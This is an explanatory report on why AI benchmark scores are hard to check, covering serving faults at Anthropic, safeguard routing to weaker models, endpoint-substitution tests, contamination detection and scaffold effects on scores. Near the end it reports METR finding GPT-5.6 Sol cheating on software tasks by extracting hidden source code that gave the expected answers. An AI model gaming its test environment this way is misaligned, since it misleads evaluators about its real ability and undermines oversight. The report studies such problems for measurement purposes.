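In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in its serving system. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Another fault corrupted the output of some TPU servers.

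The third fault involved numerical precision. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account, explains that some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones. This mismatch could change which token ranked as most likely from one step to another, and sometimes the system excluded the best token from the choices. The same prompt might work in one request and fail in the next.

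Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident log, dates the routing fault from 5 August to 4 September. The company's evaluations had not detected it. A benchmark might miss such a fault because it affects only some of the questions. Suppose a tester ran 500 questions at the worst hour, and 80 of them went to the wrong servers. If accuracy on those 80 fell by 10 percentage points, the total score would fall by 1.6 points. A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the drop would look like chance.

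For a few weeks, the risk of a misrouted request under the same model name also depended on where the customer had bought access. According to the unofficial summary, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and affected less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud's.

Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. In 2024 an employee, Jason Clinton, had said that the model file never changed and that all servers ran exactly the same software (quoted in Willison, 2024). Outsiders can't check either statement. The 2025 faults also show that a server can produce bad answers from the right weights, so an unchanged model file doesn't guarantee good answers.

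Settings around a model can change its answers too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in the company's coding software in spring 2026:

| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits, slightly weaker answers |
| Old reasoning deleted at every turn after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful, repetitive answers |
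| System prompt asked for shorter replies | 16 to 20 April | 3% drop in one evaluation |

The model names stayed the same throughout, and the API was not affected. A tester who used the coding software in March and the API in April could have found a difference and wrongly attributed it to the model. Anthropic itself found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems.

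### Requests that go to another model

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes problems independent testers had with Claude Fable 5's safeguards, which at launch passed some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts automatically, and Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. The API refused flagged prompts unless the tester had chosen to have Opus 4.8 answer them.

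Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 in two ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. If both scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8 supplied the difference of about 38 points, which is about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5. On Vals AI's overall index, the two methods gave nearly equal scores of 75.14% and 74.92%, presumably because few of those tasks triggered the safeguards.

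Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 still answered certain requests for help with AI research, but that Anthropic limited its effectiveness on them without telling users. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The share could be much higher in a benchmark of AI research tasks, and a tester would have no log or refusals to show which answers were affected.

The routing has also changed since launch. By August, Fable 5 was passing flagged biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier (the program that flags requests), which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. A biology benchmark run in June and again in late August would therefore have measured two different mixtures of models under the name Fable 5.

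Similar checks now apply to Anthropic's other large models. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can pass requests to Opus 4.8, and the checks cover files and web search results as well as the user's message. If a test lets the model search the web, a new search result could trigger a switch to Opus 4.8 even if the question is the same.

### Retired models

Once a provider retires a closed model, measurements of it cannot be repeated. In January 2024, OpenAI shut down davinci, the GPT-3 model that Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues had timed in 2022, so their figures for it can no longer be checked against the real service. Anyone with enough hardware can still run BLOOM, an open-weight model of about the same size from 2022.

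Researchers may get little warning before a company withdraws a model. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users of its Codex programming models three days' notice that it would end access. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred papers had relied on Codex. After protests, OpenAI kept the models available to researchers who applied for access.

A model can also become unavailable for reasons outside the developer's control. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models within days of their launch, according to Lawfare (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July, but any test scheduled in between had to wait.

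### Does GPT-4o get worse at certain hours?

A snapshot might give better answers at some times than at others, even without an announced change. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) looked for regular cycles in the quality of answers to a single physics question. From 5 August to 31 October 2025, they sent the question to one GPT-4o snapshot ten times every three hours, always with the same prompt and a temperature of 1. They collected 6,930 answers, with a gap of about a day in October.

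The question, from the German Physics Olympiad, was how long two batteries can power two bulbs in different circuits. Only one of the four answer statements was true. GPT-4o earned 0.25 points for each statement it correctly selected or left out, so random guessing would average 0.5. Its mean score was 0.632, with a standard deviation of 0.260, and its scores showed no significant trend over the three months.

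Tschisgale and Wulff then used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements down into sine waves of different periods. Six periods stood out: 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. The sum of these waves varies by 0.139 between its highest and lowest points, so a tester who picked a bad hour could get a score about 14 points lower, on a scale of 100, than one who picked a good hour. Tschisgale and Wulff report that the cycles explain 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages.

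That percentage does not fit the paper's own amplitudes, which range from 0.0144 to 0.0165. A sine wave's variance is half its squared amplitude:

variance of the six waves = ½ × (0.0159² + 0.0145² + 0.0150² + 0.0165² + 0.0151² + 0.0144²) ≈ 0.0007

If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.260, averages of ten should have a variance of about 0.260²/10, or 0.0068. The six waves account for about 10% of that variance. Without the halving, they would account for about 21%, close to the published figure. Either the true share is about half what the paper reports, or the listed amplitudes are too small.

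Another check suggests that the cycles may be even smaller. If GPT-4o's accuracy never changed, random differences between answers would still produce a variance of 0.0068. Cycles that explained a fifth of the variance would raise it to about 0.0082. The paper's formula and published values imply an actual variance of about 0.0069, so the averages varied hardly more than they would by chance.

The significance test is also too lenient. Tschisgale and Wulff analysed about 87 frequencies and compared each with a threshold that random data would exceed 5% of the time. Even with no cycles, about four frequencies should exceed it by chance, and the paper lists six. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would exceed it in roughly a quarter of such experiments. Neighbouring frequencies are not fully independent, so this figure is approximate, but ruling out chance would require a stricter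 threshold that accounts for all 87 comparisons.

The periods don't match a simple daily rhythm either, since no peak appeared at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this with a daily pattern that changes over the week, which should produce peaks at 21.0 and 28.0 hours. One observed peak was at exactly 21.0 hours, but the other was at 30.9, nearly two steps from 28.0 on the frequency grid. They attribute the mismatch to limited resolution.

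Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that server load causes the cycles. A busy provider could save computing power by shortening prompts or sending requests to a quantized copy, and either could make answers worse. But they did not measure load, and they tested only one question on one provider's model. They propose running a local model on the same schedule to see whether the cycles disappear. Until someone does this, the study provides only weak evidence that the cycles exist, and none about their cause. Spreading a test evenly over a whole week, as the study advises, is still an easy precaution.

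### Comparing two sets of answers

Testers can check whether an endpoint serves a particular model by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy of that model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) frame this as a two-sample test in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts to both and tests whether the two sets of answers differ more than two sets from the same model would.

Suppose the prompt asks for a random number. The trusted copy answers 42 in 70% of cases and 37 in 30%, while the endpoint answers 42 in 40% and 37 in 60%. One measure of the difference is:

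D = a + b − 2c

In this example, a is the chance that two answers from the copy match (0.58), b is the same chance for the endpoint (0.52), and c is the chance that one answer from each match (0.46). This gives a D of 0.18. D would be zero if the copy gave each number as often as the endpoint did. To check whether 0.18 could be due to chance, the tester mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates D, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D of at least 0.18, the tester reports a difference. For longer answers, Gao, Liang and Guestrin replaced exact matches with a measure of how many positions in two texts agree.

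*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that a test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models. A flag shows that an endpoint's outputs differ from the reference, but not whether the provider used another model, a quantized copy or different settings.

A dishonest provider could also notice when the same question is asked many times and send those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sending each prompt to the endpoint only once. The tester runs the same prompt many times on a local copy of the claimed model. The tester then scores every answer by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens the answer's words tend to be, and ranks the endpoint's answer among the local ones. If the endpoint serves the same model, its answers across the prompts should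 be spread evenly over the ranks, with about a tenth in each tenth of the ranking.

### Catching occasional substitution

A provider could save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. This is harder to detect, because most answers are genuine and honest providers also differ in their settings. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for this case. It uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is:

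z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

The sums run over the tokens of the answer. For each token, s measures how unlikely the token is under the claimed model, H is the average s expected from that model at that point, and σ² is the variance of s. If z follows a normal curve, only about one in 740 answers from the claimed model should have a z above 3. If 20 of 200 answers come from another model, several of those 20 may have a z above 3.

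A higher temperature makes all of an honest provider's answers more surprising, so *API-TAIL* adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores for the whole batch centre on zero before counting the answers that score above 3. The tester sets the alarm threshold by running the claimed model locally with 16 to 19 plausible combinations of settings. One check of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU.

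TokenRhythm reports a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints for two open-weight models. It assessed ten other endpoints separately because they used very low precision, added their own system prompts or ignored the temperature setting, so false alarms may be more common across the full range of hosts.

TokenRhythm tested detection by mixing a substitute model's answers into those of the claimed model. When 10% of the answers came from the substitute, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and the median rate was 99%. The failures involved closely related models. When Qwen3.6-27B was substituted for its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, the test caught it 69% of the time if the answers came from one host, but never if they came from the developer's own platform. Doubling the requests to 400 did not help.

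### Fingerprints from single words

Bruckner's method does not require access to the model's weights. The tester asks an endpoint for trivial one-word answers, such as a random number, a colour or the result of a coin flip, in four languages. Each model's answers are consistent. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Qwen3-Max chose 42 every time. The tester then compares the distribution of answers with one from a trusted endpoint.

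Bruckner tested 165 models and reports an equal error rate of 7.3%. This means that when the threshold is set so that the two error rates match, the test rejects 7.3% of genuine endpoints and accepts 7.3% of impostors. With only 8 of the 40 combinations of question and language, or about 120 one-word requests, the rate rises to 10.6%.

| Test | What the tester needs | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
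| Rank-based test (Zhu and colleagues) | The claimed model's weights | 5% by design | 0% at 10% substitution with 200 requests, in *API-TAIL*'s comparison |
| *API-TAIL* | The claimed model's weights | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings at 10% substitution with 200 requests |
| Single-token fingerprints (Bruckner) | A trusted endpoint | 7.3% | 92.7% when another model answers every request |

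The detection rates are not directly comparable, because Bruckner's impostors answered every request and the others answered one in ten. The developers of a competing method made the comparison with the rank-based test. They also raised the test's alarm threshold to allow for the different settings an honest provider might use, whereas Zhu and colleagues designed the test for someone who knows the settings. At the new threshold, its false-alarm rate was at most 0.3%, far below the intended 5%, which helps explain why it detected nothing.

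Bruckner's false-alarm rate also comes from favourable conditions, because the genuine comparisons are between two halves of one model's answers. When the reference comes from a different host, the chance that a genuine pair looks more alike than an impostor pair falls from 97.1% to 88.0%.

Error rates of this size make a single flag weak evidence if substitution is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 endpoints serve the wrong model. A test with Bruckner's error rates would catch about 4.6 of them and falsely flag about 6.9 of the other 95, so most flagged endpoints would be serving the right model. A tester should repeat the check on another day before accusing anyone.

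Some methods also estimate how much traffic goes to the substitute. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask for random numbers and strings and count the answers that look untypical of the claimed model. If 5% of the claimed model's answers look untypical, 65% of the substitute's do, and 23% of the endpoint's do, the substitute's share is (23 − 5) / (65 − 5), or 30%. The calculation requires samples from the substitute, so the tester must already have guessed which model it might be. When the substitute answered 30% of requests, the method detected it 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms. Those figures cover only pairs of models that the method could tell apart well enough in advance.

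### Hosts of the same open-weight model

These tests also find many differences when nobody has swapped the model. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same model and flagged 14 as different. They attribute the differences to quantization and low-level code, two of the causes that Artificial Analysis found for lower accuracy at some endpoints. So a model's name and public weights don't fully determine the answers customers get.

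Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts offering the same model. In 10 of them, the answers were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. That doesn't show they were further apart than two different models typically are, as Bruckner describes them. Some of the ten were very far apart, however. For Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between two hosts was 0.716, well above the median of 0.463 for different models.

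Hosts also differ in speed, maximum prompt length and how they report errors. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied Chinese hosting services in the last quarter of 2025, when 23 providers offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. They calculate that routing requests among hosts would have raised the average output speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90% compared with the developer's own API. They work for a company that runs such a routing service. They did not establish that the answers were equally good, and a faster host may have used lower precision.

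If a tester finds that two hosts of an open-weight model give different results, they can run the published weights and see which host's results are closer. The record of any such test should include the host's name, the date and the stated precision, since another host may give different results.

### When the developer is the only source

Testers don't have the weights of a closed model, so they can't use the rank-based test or *API-TAIL* on it, but they can check a reseller against the developer's own API. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked ten gateways, which are services that resell access to many companies' models. They trained a program to recognise each model from its answers to 55 questions, then applied it to the gateways.

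The program recognised 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own API as GPT-5's. The figure was also 97% at the best gateway, but 35% at another and 13% at the worst. A hidden system prompt or a shortened answer could lower the figure even if the gateway used GPT-5. Still, 13% is hard to explain if the gateway passed every request to GPT-5 unchanged.

This check assumes that the developer's API is working properly. In late August 2025, a far larger share of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers on Anthropic's API than on Google Cloud. A tester who found a difference between the two at the time might have blamed Google Cloud, although the fault was mostly on Anthropic's side.

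Nobody outside the company has an independent reference for checking the developer's own API. A tester can save a set of answers, send the same prompts again a month later and compare the two sets with a two-sample test. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, something has changed, but the test can't show whether it was the weights, the precision, the system prompt or the routing. If they don't, the endpoint has been consistent on those prompts. The test would still miss a quantized or otherwise different model that the developer could have been serving since the first day, because the saved answers would have come from that model too.

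The choice of prompts also limits what a tester can detect. A request for a random colour should not trigger a biology safeguard, so someone who checked Fable 5 with Bruckner's questions could have found the same fingerprint every week, even while Opus 4.8 was answering many of the science questions in a benchmark. The method also needs a direct one-word reply, so Bruckner left out models that always reason before they answer. As it stands, it can't be applied to many of the strongest closed models.

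## What does a high score mean when the training data are secret?

Even if an endpoint serves the right model without faults, a test score may overstate the model's ability. The training data may have included the test questions or their answers, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but its training data contained a fifth of the questions with their answers. If it gets 95% of that fifth right, its score is:

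0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%

The tester sees only the 67%, which could equally come from a better model that had seen none of the questions.

Contamination was one reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a leading coding benchmark, in February 2026. OpenAI had created this version of the benchmark, which has 500 tasks from public software projects. In each task, the model repairs a real fault, and hidden tests from the original project check the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. One set of hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the Django web software had introduced it. The model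 could have learned this from public release notes without seeing the benchmark.

Only the developer can search secret training data for passages that also appear in a test, and no developer in the 2025 transparency index adequately disclosed the overlap.

### Copies, paraphrases and questions that testers sent

An exact copy of test material is the easiest kind of contamination to find, because a search for matching words will catch it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that such searches become less reliable when the training data contain a paraphrase. Related material can also raise a score. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test built from Wikipedia articles. Almost every language model trains on Wikipedia, and whether this counts as contamination depends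 on whether the test is meant to measure reading or knowledge.

Researchers can also contaminate a test by running it on a closed model, because the company may train on the items they send. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations in ChatGPT's web interface but, from March 2023, not on text sent through the API. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 212 relevant papers on ChatGPT from late November 2022 to early October 2023. Ninety of them, or 42%, had used the web interface. Together they had sent OpenAI about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets, including almost all of the items in more than half of those datasets.

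These counts measure how much data was exposed to OpenAI. Nobody outside the company knows which conversations it trained on, and the review did not test whether scores rose afterwards. The 4.7 million items are also not all test questions. About 94% came from datasets that the papers had used as a whole, and only about 260,000 came from portions labelled as test or development data. The total is approximate. Balloccu and colleagues assumed that a paper had used a whole dataset if it mentioned no sampling, which may inflate the count, but the count also omits unpublished experiments.

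A test question typed into a chat can be more useful for training than a copy on a web page, because it comes with instructions for the task and sometimes with the correct answer. The added text and any changes in wording also make the question harder for the developer to filter out of the training data.

### Shah and Chava's accuracy gaps

Scores alone rarely show whether contamination has occurred. One of Shah and Chava's datasets had been public for years when they tested ChatGPT on it. The results for three of their tasks in *Zero is Not Hero Yet* were:

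| Task | Labelled data public at the time? | RoBERTa-large, F1 | ChatGPT, F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Yes, from a 2014 paper | 0.976 | 0.893 | 0.083 |
| Central bank | No | 0.698 | 0.584 | 0.114 |
| Numerical claims | No | 0.964 | 0.814 | 0.151 |

Contamination would produce this pattern. If ChatGPT had trained on the labelled sentiment data, it would score higher on that task than it would through ability alone, and the gap would shrink. The difference between 0.083 and 0.151 is unlikely to be due to chance, because each score varied by less than 0.01 between runs.

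But the tasks also differ in difficulty. Shah and Chava used only the sentiment sentences on which every annotator had agreed, so the sentiment test contained only clear cases. "Positive" and "negative" also have everyday meanings, while the claim dataset uses its own rule to separate numerical claims from factual statements. RoBERTa could learn that rule from 1,715 labelled examples, but ChatGPT had only a short instruction. That instruction told ChatGPT to behave like a "sentence sentiment classifier" when the task was to detect claims, which looks like a copying error.

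The ranking of the gaps also depends on how a reader measures them. ChatGPT's shortfall from a perfect F1 was 4.4 times RoBERTa-large's on sentiment and 5.2 times on claims, but only 1.4 times on the central-bank task. By this measure, ChatGPT came closest to RoBERTa-large on the task whose data had not yet been published.

Shah and Chava ran the central-bank test before releasing the data, to rule out contamination. This kept the labels out of ChatGPT's training data, but the sentences came from meeting minutes, press conferences and speeches that were already public. For the claims task, they list contamination as one possible reason for the larger gap but say they did not investigate it. A better test would use sentiment sentences written after ChatGPT's training ended and labelled by the same rules. If contamination had narrowed the original gap, the gap should be wider on the new sentences.

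### Testing for a memorised order

Oren and colleagues developed a test, with a known false-alarm rate, for whether a model trained on a benchmark's questions. Public datasets usually list their questions in a fixed order, and a model that trained on the file may assign that order a higher probability than others. If the order is arbitrary, a model that did not train on the file is no more likely to assign the highest probability to that order than to any other. A tester who compares the original order with 99 random orders would therefore find the original most probable in only about 1 in 100 tests of such a model.

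Oren and colleagues' main version splits the file into blocks and calculates, for each block:

s = log p(original order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

A statistical test then checks whether s is above zero on average. To try it out, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on data that included ten test sets, each appearing between 1 and 100 times. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, the detection threshold was around four copies.

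The test's false-alarm rate holds only if the order of the questions is arbitrary. MMLU consists of many separate files, and Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of them because the test gave positive results on them even for models that could not have trained on MMLU. The test also misses paraphrases and copies that list the questions in a different order.

"Black box" in the paper's title means that the tester doesn't need the model's weights or training data, but the test still requires the probability that the model assigns to text the tester supplies. APIs that return only text don't provide this, nor do those that add probabilities only for the generated tokens.

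### Asking the model to complete test items

A tester who sees only a model's text output can give the model part of a test item and ask for the rest. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test models this way on SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns per task and model. GPT-5.2 produced the key lines of one original fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix from the task's ID alone.

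Verbatim details like these are strong evidence of exposure, because a model is unlikely to guess them. But OpenAI published individual examples, not the share of tasks each model could reproduce, so nobody can calculate how many points contamination added to each model's score.

A model that fails to complete an item may still have trained on it. Balloccu and colleagues point out that some closed models have filters that block long matches with their training data. Training on an item can also improve a model's answers without making it memorise the text.

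*Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways to detect whether a model had trained on a passage, using six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models had to continue a passage, fill in a missing name, pick the original from among paraphrases, or rank passages by how likely they were to come from a named document. Half of the passages dated from 2020, so the models had probably trained on them. The other half came from scientific papers and Wikipedia pages dated after the models' training.

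Janicki and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen old passage above a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives 0.5, and every result fell between 0.42 and 0.57. Stronger models often found the right answer without having seen the passage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the original for 92% of the old scientific papers, but also for 82% of the new ones. The probes may work somewhat better than these figures show, because the researchers could not confirm that the models had trained on the old passages.

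### Adding related text to the prompt

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) uses a less direct test, in which a model predicts the next token of a document, first on its own and then with excerpts from similar documents in the same dataset. The excerpts tend to help prediction on unfamiliar text, because they show the model the style and vocabulary, and hinder it on memorised text.

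The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that got worse. In one example with a small open model, the excerpts changed 13 predictions for a patent text from the training data and made 11 of them worse, for a score of 0.85. For a patent text from 2025, they changed 11 and made one worse, for a score of 0.09. Across 11 open models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen datasets with an average AUC of 0.95. It needs only text output and at most 3,200 API calls per dataset.

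However, the method did not work on Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model has to continue the document, but 93% of the replies without excerpts were in the voice of a chat assistant, and the correct next token appeared at only about 1% of positions. The method also relies on prefill, which here means that the tester writes the beginning of the model's reply, not the processing phase of the same name. Lau and colleagues note that some providers have withdrawn this option for newer models. Better models pose another problem, because they predict ordinary text so well that the excerpts change few predictions.

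### Comparing old and new questions

A tester can compare a model's scores on old and new questions through any API. Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 old questions right and 74% of 500 new ones. The 6-point drop is more than twice its standard error of 2.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the new questions may be harder. A tester can check this with an open-weight model that finished training before anyone wrote either set. If that model also scores 6 points lower on the new questions, a difference in difficulty could explain the drop without contamination.

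Differences between question sets also cause errors in more elaborate methods. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested a method that compares a suspected dataset with one the model has not seen. They applied it to three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, using two benchmarks' training questions as the suspected sets and their test questions as the unseen sets. All six results falsely indicated that the model had trained on the suspected questions, probably because those questions differed from the test questions in style or difficulty.

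Zarzecki and colleagues tested three detection methods across 25 models and got the right result in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. All three methods used token probabilities, so outsiders could not apply them in this form to a closed model that returns only text. The researchers conclude that statistical detection can't yet replace disclosure of the training data.

Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can hide signs of earlier contamination. Existing methods also detected almost no evidence of contamination after an advanced reasoning model was trained on test questions with worked solutions. For many of today's top-ranked models, a negative result is therefore weak evidence that the model was not trained on the test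 questions.

### New questions, private tests and public summaries

Testers can avoid much of the problem by writing questions after a model's training has ended. They need to know when it ended, and Lau and colleagues found no public cutoff dates for Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. New question sets are also often small. Lau and colleagues used 25 problems from a 2026 mathematics contest, and a score of 80% on 25 problems has a standard error of 8 percentage points. Later models may train on the questions once they are published, so testers have to keep writing new ones, which makes scores from different months harder to compare.

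A private test stays off the web, but to test a closed model, the tester must still send the questions to the provider's servers. The tester can withhold the answers, but otherwise the main protection is the provider's promise not to train on the questions, and outsiders can't check whether the provider keeps it. If the provider did train on them, its models would have an advantage that rivals couldn't get from public data. Testers can avoid this risk with an open-weight model by running it on their own machines.

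Private tests also make mistakes harder to find. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The best models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 of the 80 percentage points came from broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete repairs. In others, models may have guessed unstated requirements or learned them in training. Outsiders can inspect the public tasks for such errors, but they depend on a private test's owner to find and report them.

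Outsiders may also learn something from the training-data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires. In July 2025, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) set a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. Providers have had to publish them for newly released general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 and have until 2 August 2027 to do so for models already on the market, according to the Spanish government site datos.gob.es (2025).

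A summary of the training data can make contamination more plausible, for instance by naming the website that supplied a benchmark's questions. But a tester can't use it to check whether the data include a particular question or a paraphrase of it. Developers could report how many of each benchmark's questions they found in the training data, and how they searched for them, without releasing the data.

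## Can a score published by the developer be checked?

Developers usually announce a new model with a table of benchmark scores. Anyone with API access can run many of the same benchmarks, but a different result doesn't mean the developer's score is wrong. The two tests may have used different prompts, tools or questions, and developers often leave out these details.

### The choices behind a score

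Testers run even simple benchmarks in different ways. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI compared four programs that testers use to run it. Only two of them tell the model to think step by step. The default temperature is 0 in one program, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, though with so few questions, chance could explain that range.

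A score also depends on the grading rules. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format on its own version of GPQA Diamond. Yi-34B-Chat, an older open-weight model, scored 15%, well below the 25% that guessing would give. A more lenient grader could have given the same answers a higher score.

A developer can also allow several attempts. A model with a 60% chance of solving a problem has an 84% chance of solving it at least once in two independent attempts. Or the developer can have the model answer many times and submit its most common answer.

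For agents, the scaffold usually matters most. This is the software that gives the model prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The type of API can also matter. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own API and the standard OpenAI-style one on tau-bench, a test with simulated customers.

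Such effects occur partly because the scaffold determines which earlier information a model can use. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the model must work out by playing. The official test software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history became too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test that kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Its official score of 7.8% came from a different set of games, so comparing it with 38.3% would exaggerate the effect.

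ARC Prize is the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Its co-founder François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that every API customer can use but ruled out software built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes results for both a standard set-up and one that uses the provider's own memory features. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives best scores of 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with the provider's memory features. The standard set-up is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the other is closer to what a developer's customers get.

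In the standard set-up, Astra's score also varied widely with reasoning effort, the setting for how long a model thinks. It scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum, but 35.2% with reasoning switched off. With the provider's memory features, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort level. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the effort level and the scaffold.

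Developers sometimes don't run every task in a benchmark. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 334 of those 477 tasks, it would score 70.0%. Its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

Missing answers can have a much larger effect. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 at high effort returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier puzzle benchmark. It got 82% of those right, but counting the missing answers as wrong would lower the score to about 30%. The answers that came back first were more accurate, so the 37 tasks were probably easier than average. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

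Cheating makes scoring harder still. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited the test environment, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

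### How much could be chance?

The standard error of an accuracy score depends on the score, p, and the number of questions, n:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 75% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/198), or about 3.1 percentage points. If two testers each used their own set of 198 questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 4.4 points. Chance could then easily explain a gap of 6 points, but a gap of 10 would be unusual.

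Two testers who use the same questions should agree more closely. Suppose a model always gets the same 65% of the questions right, always gets another 15% wrong, and has an even chance on each of the rest. Its average score is 75%, and only the 40 or so uncertain questions make the score vary between runs. The standard error between runs is about 1.6 points, roughly half the figure from the formula.

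Agents' scores can vary more because an early decision affects everything that follows. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two scaffolds. The score changed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The machine that runs the agent's code can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* found a 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources. Chance or the test machine could therefore explain a lead of two or three points on such a benchmark, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the largest scaffold effects.

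### Most GPQA scores hold up

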